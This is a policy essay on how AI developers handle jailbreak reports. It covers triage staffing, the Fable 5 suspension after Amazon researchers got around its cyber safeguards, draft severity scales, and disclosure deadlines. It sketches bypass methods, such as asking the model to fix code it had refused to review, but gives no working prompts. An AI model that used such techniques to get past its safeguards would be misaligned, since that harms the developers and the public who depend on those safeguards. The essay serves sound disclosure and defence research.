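Published rules should reduce invalid reports, because finders can check their own work first. Shared repairs should save engineers time. But year-round channels would bring in more reports, so a developer that opens one without hiring more staff could leave finders waiting longer.

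Google objects to taking jailbreak reports because, it says, fixing such problems requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If so, developers gain more from reading reports promptly than Google's position suggests.

In the medium term they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports by one standard with help from outside specialists. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share fixes. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers support, and release statistics, including how long fixes took for each model.

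The main staffing advantage of the clearinghouse is that one group of biologists and chemists could serve every developer. But it would have its own queue, and the proposal doesn't say how many people it would need or what they would cost.

### British advice to prepare first

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post on the developer's side of the problem, *From bugs to bypasses*. It draws partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition to break the safeguards of AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the post's main principles for programmes that take reports of safeguard bypasses.

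A programme's scope should be clear, so that participants know what counts as success. Before opening a programme, developers should review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find. Otherwise many of the first reports will describe problems that staff could have found. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing them. A reference number would let the teacher ask about her report and help analysts recognize duplicates of reports they have already handled.

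The two agencies warned that triaging and managing reports could take considerable effort, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Their bluntest point, which Rowe gives in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, is that a developer without mature internal processes might not handle reported bypasses properly. This is because, as in the queue example, opening a public form can increase the number of reports overnight, while hiring and training staff takes months. Opening a form too early can also do some harm, because finders send working jailbreaks to an organisation that isn't ready to protect or use them.

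A team can reduce the number of reports it receives by restricting who can submit them. According to the NCSC post quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), open programmes bring more varied submissions, while invite-only ones make risks easier to manage. The post suggests a hybrid in which anyone can report and trusted testers get extra access. Anthropic (2025) made its May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. That is a sensible way to protect a small team, but it would have excluded the teacher unless she had applied and shown relevant experience.

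### What developers have disclosed about staffing

Anthropic has said more than most developers about how it staffs its response. On 30 June 2026, after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to monitor its key jailbreak submission channels 24 hours a day, seven days a week. At about the same time, it launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as unpaid but unusually open. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

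Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs even before allowing for holidays and illness. The person on duty at three in the morning can acknowledge a report and try the prompts, but probably can't judge a biology transcript and train a new filter as well, so the team's usefulness will depend on which specialists it can reach at that hour. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed their severity. A serious report therefore gets little benefit from this promise while it waits for someone to rate it.

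Anthropic also said that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Those people were strengthening the safeguards in advance, so the number of people who read reports may not have doubled.

The announcement doesn't specify the monitoring team's size, any target response times or which channels count as key. No large AI developer appears to have published how many people handle its jailbreak reports, or how long finders wait for a human reply or a fix. Piao and colleagues found that many disclosure policies promise some kind of response, but the policies don't show whether developers keep that promise.

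This makes the queue example hard to apply to any real company. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has capacity to spare, is close to its limit or is falling further behind every day. Three monthly figures would help a lot: the number of reports received, the median time to a first human reply and the median time to a fix. The clearinghouse statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would supply only part of this information.

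### Report floods in software

Some software projects are far more open about their queues. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program and library maintained by a small team. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that perhaps thirty billion copies exist.

The curl project started paying finders in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026 because low-quality reports, many of them written with AI, were overwhelming the team (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). It moved reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub and moved it back a month later, still without payment. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, lists features the team had missed on GitHub, including comments hidden from finders and labels for reports. GitHub also e-mailed the full text of each private report, with no way to turn this off.

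Report quality then improved sharply, and the workload went up. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April junk reports had stopped being a problem and the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of submissions as vulnerabilities, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Good reports take more work than bad ones because, for each real vulnerability, somebody has to write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, write an advisory and discuss it all with the finder. About another 43 per cent of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, which still needed an engineer's attention, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026).

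By late May the curl project was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, says that he was spending nearly all his working time on them and was worried about his colleagues. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Because curl assigns CVE numbers, it must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, so the pause risked breaking this rule. No such case came up, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, judged the break a success but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it.

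The reports resumed, and in early September Stenberg (2026) told the project's mailing list that the team had paused assessments again a few days before a release. But when a report of a serious flaw arrived on 15 September, the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. An overloaded team can still act fast on urgent reports if someone looks at every report early enough to spot them.

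Since 26 October the project has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg concedes in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he hopes that more people will share the work.

AI developers can copy only part of this. Stenberg asks finders for a short summary written by a human, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a patch. Someone who reports a jailbreak can supply the summary, the prompts and a count of attempts, but can't patch a closed model. For the same reason, public discussion wouldn't bring the developer much help with repairs. A month's pause would also be riskier. Before September, curl had last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023, but a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon can't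 assume that the next report will be minor.

Large organisations have struggled too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) said it had been unable to clear a backlog that built up in early 2024, partly because submissions kept accelerating. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said at a conference in April that the ability to keep up "is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

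Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically added these details only to entries that meet its priority criteria. An entry qualifies, for example, if its flaw is on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

NIST at least announced which work it would leave undone. Its database still lists the entries it doesn't analyse, so other people can study them. If an AI developer lets private reports pile up, nobody else can read them, and the finders don't know that they are waiting in vain.

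Money doesn't always solve the problem either. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were invalid. The reports sent to curl, by contrast, had become good, but both projects received more than their staff could handle.

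Nobody has published comparable figures for jailbreak reports, but they probably follow the same trend, since a language model can vary a prompt and write up the result as easily as it can describe a software bug.

### Can automated triage replace staff?

The companies that run bounties are already automating triage. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, uses AI to triage 70 per cent of submissions without human help and hopes to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2026. A developer might therefore reasonably ask why it should hire more analysts.

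HackenProof's own volumes suggest a smaller saving. It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as the previous December. If software handles 70 per cent, that leaves about 1,830 a month for people. Even if people read all of December's roughly 2,540 reports, their monthly load has fallen by only about 28 per cent.

The remaining reports are also likely to be the hard ones, because the spam and obvious duplicates that software removes never took long. In the queue example, suppose software removes 70 per cent of the 15 daily arrivals and leaves 4.5. If each of these takes three times as long as an average report, the software has reduced the work by only 10 per cent. The analysts can finish only 4 a day, so the backlog still grows.

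HackerOne's report volume rose 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the company began using AI agents to close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. It also expanded its human triage team, Ng reports. It began requiring finders to verify their identities before they submit, which probably deters spam but also shuts out people who need to stay anonymous.

Faster triage can also shift the backlog to the engineers who write fixes. In TechRadar, HackerOne's chief executive says customers halved the time they took to fix a critical vulnerability over the past year, while their backlog of unresolved critical ones grew nearly 29-fold. HackerOne sells services to manage such backlogs, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the two figures are compatible if AI speeds up discovery more than repair. Automated repair isn't reliable enough to close the gap unaided. TechRadar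 reports that 49.3 per cent of the AI-written patches 1Password's researchers tested in August left open at least one existing way to exploit the flaw. The patches improved considerably when the AI had proper background information, which someone who knows the product usually has to provide.

A language model that triages jailbreak reports has to read prompts written to get past language models' safeguards, and some of those prompts may work on it too. Automation is better suited to running the teacher's prompt 95 times, counting the successes and looking for earlier reports of the same technique. That could save analysts hours on every report, and a specialist would then need to read only the answers that might be dangerous. If software also closes reports by itself, somebody should regularly reread a sample of them. A universal jailbreak that the software wrongly rejects will keep working,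 and the finder has little reason to report it again.

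## Rating the severity of a jailbreak, and the Fable 5 suspension

A severity score lets an analyst with a backlog of 90 reports handle the most serious ones first. If the team works in order of arrival, a dangerous jailbreak reported this morning waits behind more than a week of trivial ones. A score also helps whoever is on duty at night decide whether to wake a specialist, and gives developers and governments a common way to discuss how bad a finding is. AI developers had no agreed score in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

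### How software teams score flaws

Software teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. It scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, scored 10 because it let attackers run their own code on servers over the internet.

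A shared severity score prevents many arguments about how serious a flaw is, but it is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the basic CVSS score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected machine faces the internet and what the business uses it for. The article cites research in which ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking them at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

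An equivalent of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) for jailbreaks would be hard to build, because most evidence of misuse is in developers' private logs. Developers will still need some way to rank jailbreaks for a long time, because they may not be able to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

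### The suspension, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Anthropic said on 30 June that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. It said that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

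Amazon's report then reached US officials. Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of it. Resilient Cyber says it reached the government from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, but doesn't say who passed it on. Neither source makes clear whether Amazon had already sent the report to Anthropic. If it hadn't, the report reached officials before the usual first step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder approaches the vendor.

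At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. It gave no details of the security concern, and the government had so far described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

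On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Was it a jailbreak at all?

In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The statement did not mention the exploit code that appeared in the 30 June account.

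The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a post by Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure. She says the Amazon team used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work, and Willison agrees.

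Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026) repeats the wording of the request as "reportedly" said and names no source. It too considers the jailbreak minor at most, but admits to very limited knowledge of the specifics.

The exploit code in Anthropic's account and the test scripts in Moussouris's may be the same thing. To check that a patch works, a programmer often writes a script that tries to trigger the flaw and confirms that the attempt fails. The same script demonstrates the exploit on an unpatched machine, so its purpose depends on who runs it and where.

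The rules Anthropic published in July for Fable 5's filters are consistent with both views. They classify fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which the filters partly allow. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic intends to block. The Amazon test could fall into any of these categories, depending on which step one considers. Still, Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same help in response to another. Even if the help was harmless, the safeguard was inconsistent, and officials could reasonably want to know how far the inconsistency went.

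### The case for acting quickly

The directive gave no reasons, so outsiders can only infer them. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep Fable 5 users from accessing those abilities. An official who learned within three days of release that researchers had bypassed those safeguards could not have known whether the flaw was minor or exposed everything Mythos 5 could do.

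Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence to find out which possibility was true. If it had been the worse one, attackers could have used those weeks to build exploits that nobody could recall. By contrast, Anthropic could restore access to a hosted model within a day. There was also no agreed standard for when a government should step in, as Anthropic acknowledged.

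These are good reasons for a short suspension, but they don't explain why officials withheld the details from the company best placed to check them. The restriction was also blunt, because it applied to users' nationality rather than to risky uses of the model, and it took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. The US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. That testing, which Anthropic says took thousands of hours and included other outside groups and its own staff, had produced no universal jailbreak.

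Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This claim seems too strong if suspensions are rare and brief. But Techzine reports that OpenAI, "seemingly spooked", held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and chose a staggered release instead. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

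### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested whether the reported technique gave attackers anything new. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration; it lists eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 took little away from attackers, particularly because Kimi K2.7 is openly available.

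Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because less capable models can also do easy tasks. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 then finds them too. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos but doesn't describe such a test. It also ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

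Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In July FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI had tested leading models with several hundred thousand automated prompts and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Since the model was offline for most of June, FAR.AI probably tested it with the new filter, so the result is weak evidence about the version that worried officials.

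### The new filter and its cost

Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified that the new filter blocks Amazon's technique over 99 per cent of the time, but Anthropic claims only the broader endorsement.

A persistent attacker might still get through. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the failed attempts.

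Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably benign, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past a filter still reaches only low-risk material. It calls this buffer a safety margin. Fable 5 already had a much larger margin than earlier models, and Anthropic hasn't published how many more harmless requests the new filter blocks. If the increase were half a percentage point, a company whose programmers send 20,000 harmless requests a day would have another 100 blocked each day.

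When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's own test is right, the new filter denies an attacker very little. Its main value may have been to show officials that Anthropic could close a reported gap quickly.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 30 June Anthropic also announced that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

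| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
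| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore produce attacks that impress experts but take an hour of careful prompting each time. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise if only some of the model's exploits work and it takes an expert to tell which.

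A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever it would score on the other axes. This rule could save a short-staffed team a lot of work, because an analyst can give the same task to a few widely available models and, if they all do it, doesn't need to wait for a specialist. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would have been CJS-0. That rating isn't independent support for Anthropic's view, since the company drafted the scale after the dispute and with it in mind.

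The total sets a minimum level, which the rater can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it. The jailbreak might be narrow or unreliable but have led the model to reveal one devastating new vulnerability in widely used software. A fix might be a long way off. Or the jailbreak might be much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw. Without this rule, adding up the scores could badly underrate a narrow, secret jailbreak with one terrible result.

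Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that capability gain depends on the date. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial and the jailbreak serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbroken model that finds it today provides zero capability gain, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 because the flaw is just as damaging on any unpatched server.

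A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what is urgent, but it means a rating can fall while a report waits. If a rival releases a free model with the same ability two months later, the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker anything extra, even though nobody has fixed it.

### How publication can raise the rating

Suppose a finder gets a model to write working attacks on several kinds of web software, well beyond what free tools can do, but only with skilled prompting. She reports the technique privately and later publishes it. Anthropic's top score for capability gain is 4, and this example assumes the other axes have the same maximum.

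| Axis | While private | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

In this example, totals of 1 to 4 are Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. These bands are invented and aren't Anthropic's cut-offs. The jailbreak goes from Medium to High on the day she publishes, although the model hasn't changed. If she also releases a program that does the skilled prompting for the user, ease of weaponization could go from 1 to 4, which would bring the total to 13, or Critical.

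Disclosing the vulnerabilities that the jailbreak uncovered can have the opposite effect. If the finder reports them to the makers of the web software, who then patch them, and scanners are updated to detect them, finding them again is of little further use. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whether the finder reveals the jailbreak or the vulnerabilities.

A public jailbreak deserves a faster response than a secret one, but scoring it higher rewards the behaviour that coordinated disclosure is supposed to discourage. A finder who publishes gets immediate attention, while one who keeps quiet gets a lower score and perhaps a longer wait. Giving a secret jailbreak a score of 0 also assumes that nobody else has found it, which neither the finder nor the developer can be sure of.

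Developers could avoid the problem by recording two ratings, one for the present (Medium in the example) and one for the day after publication (High). The team could use the first to order its queue and the second to decide how soon it needs a fix. CVSS does something similar by leaving the state of known attacks out of its base score and covering it in separate, optional metrics.

### Who rates, and would others agree?

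The CJS scale lets a developer grade flaws in its own product. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own scoring system, and would prefer an outside body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing a score for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, but the concern is still fair. Techzine likewise sees Anthropic as trying to set the rules for its industry.

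The rule against lowering a rating offers only limited protection, because the developer assigns the scores that go into the total and can decide that there is nothing to rate. When Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to provide meaningful help with high-risk activities.

Honest raters may disagree too, especially about capability gain, since they have to know what every other available tool can do. Take a well-known jailbreak that scores 3 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. If one rater gives it 0 for capability gain, it is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. If another gives it 1, the total is 11, which is High under the invented bands. That one-point disagreement moves the jailbreak three levels, while the same disagreement on any other axis would move it one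 level at most. Anthropic hasn't published any test of how often raters agree.

The scale also leaves out the setting in which someone uses the model. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak could do far more damage with a model that can act on a company's live systems than with a customer service chatbot. A developer often can't see what its customers have connected to the model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber says most organisations never made that adjustment for CVSS and doubts they will for jailbreaks.

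Rating systems can differ on what makes a jailbreak worse. 0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10, based partly on how many models and vendors they affect, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation* page. Under the CJS scale, a technique that works on several companies' models might score lower, if raters decide that an attacker who can use one of those models gains nothing from another. Anthropic's draft would be clearer if it specified whether raters should compare a jailbroken model with rival models whose safeguards are intact or with rivals that have also been jailbroken.

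Finally, the scale covers only cyber misuse. The teacher's biology transcripts would get no rating, and neither would instructions for defrauding pensioners, because Anthropic treats fraud without hacking as outside its cyber filters. Breadth, ease and discoverability could apply to biology with little change. Capability gain would be much harder to measure, because nobody can safely check whether a recipe for a weapon works, whereas an exploit can be run on a test machine. The CJS scale arose from outside pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same pressure, rather than the severity of the danger, explains why Anthropic made its reporting channel more open for cyber jailbreaks than for biological and similar weapons.

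### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is also limited to cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) calls the two frameworks strikingly similar, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one. The Forum advises against relying on its framework yet and is taking comments until 21 December.

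The Forum scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each. A jailbreak gets a 3 for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity without redesign, which should leave raters less to argue about than a general question about breadth. If a jailbreak scores 0, the Forum still expects developers to handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

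Capability gain is again the most important score. Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. If this means a jailbreak with a small gain can't rate highly just by being easy and famous, a one-point disagreement would matter less than under simple addition.

The top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as the same model without safeguards. Anthropic's top score instead depends on whether the output reaches expert level. The two scores could differ for a less capable model, since a jailbreak might remove all its safeguards without producing expert-level output. Under either framework, the jailbroken model would have to outperform other available tools to score above zero.

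The Forum's discovery scale mainly measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak. A jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or unusual infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Publication can therefore still raise the rating. But an easy jailbreak may score above 0 even if its finder keeps it secret, so she should be penalized less for her discretion than under Anthropic's scale.

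Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) that the Forum will test its framework against different jailbreaks before refining it. A useful first test would be to have several developers independently rate the same ten jailbreak reports, including some about their own models, and then compare the ratings.

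## Why finders publish early, wait or stay silent

A finder with a working jailbreak can report it privately and wait, report it and set a date for publishing it, publish it at once, or tell nobody. Her interests don't always match the public's. If she publishes, she gets the credit while other people bear any harm. Staying silent avoids trouble with the developer, but the jailbreak keeps working for anyone else who finds it.

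### What sways a finder

Waiting makes sense only while a fix seems to be coming, and a finder who hears nothing back can't tell whether one is. Each week of waiting also gives someone else time to find the same jailbreak and misuse it or publish it first.

Rejecting a report can push the finder to publish sooner than ignoring it would. CERT/CC published a statement in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek called one reported jailbreak "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, while promising to keep improving its model's protection. A finder who gets such a reply may reasonably conclude that the developer sees nothing worth keeping secret. A developer that rejects a report but still wants it kept private should tell the finder so and give a reason.

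Confidentiality terms can also deter finders. The disclosure policy that OpenAI issued with its first bounty in 2023 required finders to keep details confidential until the company's security team authorized release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. A finder who accepts such terms gives up the right to decide when to publish. A broad non-disclosure agreement is worse because it may bind her even after the developer has rejected her report, so a finder who expects a rejection has a good reason not to sign.

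Some finders publish to gain credit or customers. Academics need papers, and publishing findings advertises a security company's services. Others publish to embarrass a developer into acting, which is easier to defend if they first reported the flaw privately.

Finders may also believe that publication does no harm. A LessWrong post, *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, describes a jailbreak template that worked on several developers' models. Its author reported the template privately wherever a channel existed, then published the results for each model. One reason given was that the literature already documented every technique in the template. The author still withheld the template itself, considering it the main hazard. That was sensible, because a combination of known techniques may work where each one fails alone.

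Finders who fear the consequences of reporting mostly stay silent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Testing a safeguard involves sending requests that look like abuse, so a finder who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaching the terms of use. Nobody knows how many finders stay silent for this reason, because they leave no record.

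### How disclosure deadlines work

CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch almost ready. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a patch came early, partly so that vendors wouldn't rush out poor patches. Since 2021 it has held back technical details for 30 days after a patch that arrives in time, which gives users time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

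In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected vendor and product, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. It gives no technical details. A similar notice about a jailbreak would show the public that a developer had received a report and how long it had taken to act. It might also prompt others to look for the same jailbreak, and searching is probably easier when they need only a chat window.

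A deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will keep to it. If the patch is still two weeks away when the date arrives, publishing would expose users for those two weeks, so a considerate finder will be tempted to wait. A vendor that foresees this can ignore the date. Project Zero avoids the problem by applying one public rule to every vendor, including Google. If it made an exception for one, the others would expect the same treatment. In January 2020 it said vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of its reported flaws within the deadline. Many of those vendors are large companies with security teams, so a small company might do worse.

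The teacher isn't known for publishing when a deadline passes, and a developer may well doubt that she would publish instructions for a weapon. A milder promise would be more believable, such as publishing a description of the problem without the prompts. She can also report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose deadline doesn't depend on her willingness to publish.

Both deadlines are based on the assumption that users will install a patch. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the extra 30 days serve little purpose there. For an open-weight model, a deadline can at most get the developer to fix the next version sooner.

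### A model of the best deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) works out how a body acting for the public should set a deadline. In simplified notation, let T be the day of publication and τ the day the vendor releases a patch. The patch costs C(τ), which falls if the vendor takes longer. Users lose L(τ, T), which rises each day the flaw stays unpatched, and rises faster once the flaw is public.

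The vendor bears only a share λ of users' losses, for example through lost customers. It therefore chooses τ to minimize C(τ) + λL(τ, T), whereas the best τ for society minimizes C(τ) + L(τ, T). The vendor waits until −C′(τ) = λ ∂L/∂τ, when another day's delay would save it no more than its share of the extra losses. Because λ is less than 1, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. The main result is that the public body should shorten T to speed up the patch, and that the patch and publication then sometimes fall on the same day.

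In an invented example, a fix costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes to make it, so a 60-day fix costs $60,000 and a 120-day fix costs $30,000. Until the flaw is fixed, users lose $1,000 a day while it is private and $4,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Publication | Day of fix | Cost of fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
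| At once | 60 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Day 30 | 60 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 90 | 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Never | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 120 days to release a fix, because that is when another day's delay saves it $250, a quarter of $1,000. A 60-day deadline halves the delay. A deadline shorter than 60 days doesn't bring the fix any sooner and leaves users exposed.

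The result is sensitive to λ, the share of the loss that the developer bears. That share may be very small if a jailbroken chatbot helps someone make a weapon, because most of the victims are not the developer's customers. With a share of 5 per cent, the developer would take about 268 days to fix the flaw with no deadline, and 134 days in total if the flaw were published before then. A 60-day deadline would therefore leave the flaw public and open for 74 days, at a total cost of about $384,000. Never publishing would cost about $282,000, and the best deadline would be about 134 days.

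Bad press and regulation raise the developer's share, so a finder who can attract attention can justify a shorter deadline than one who can't. The model also assumes that publication reveals details attackers can use. A finder who publishes only a description of the flaw may put about as much pressure on the developer while helping attackers far less.

### Four finders compared

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT could reproduce passages of its training data, some containing people's contact details. They described the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested a universal jailbreak on leading chatbots in 2025.

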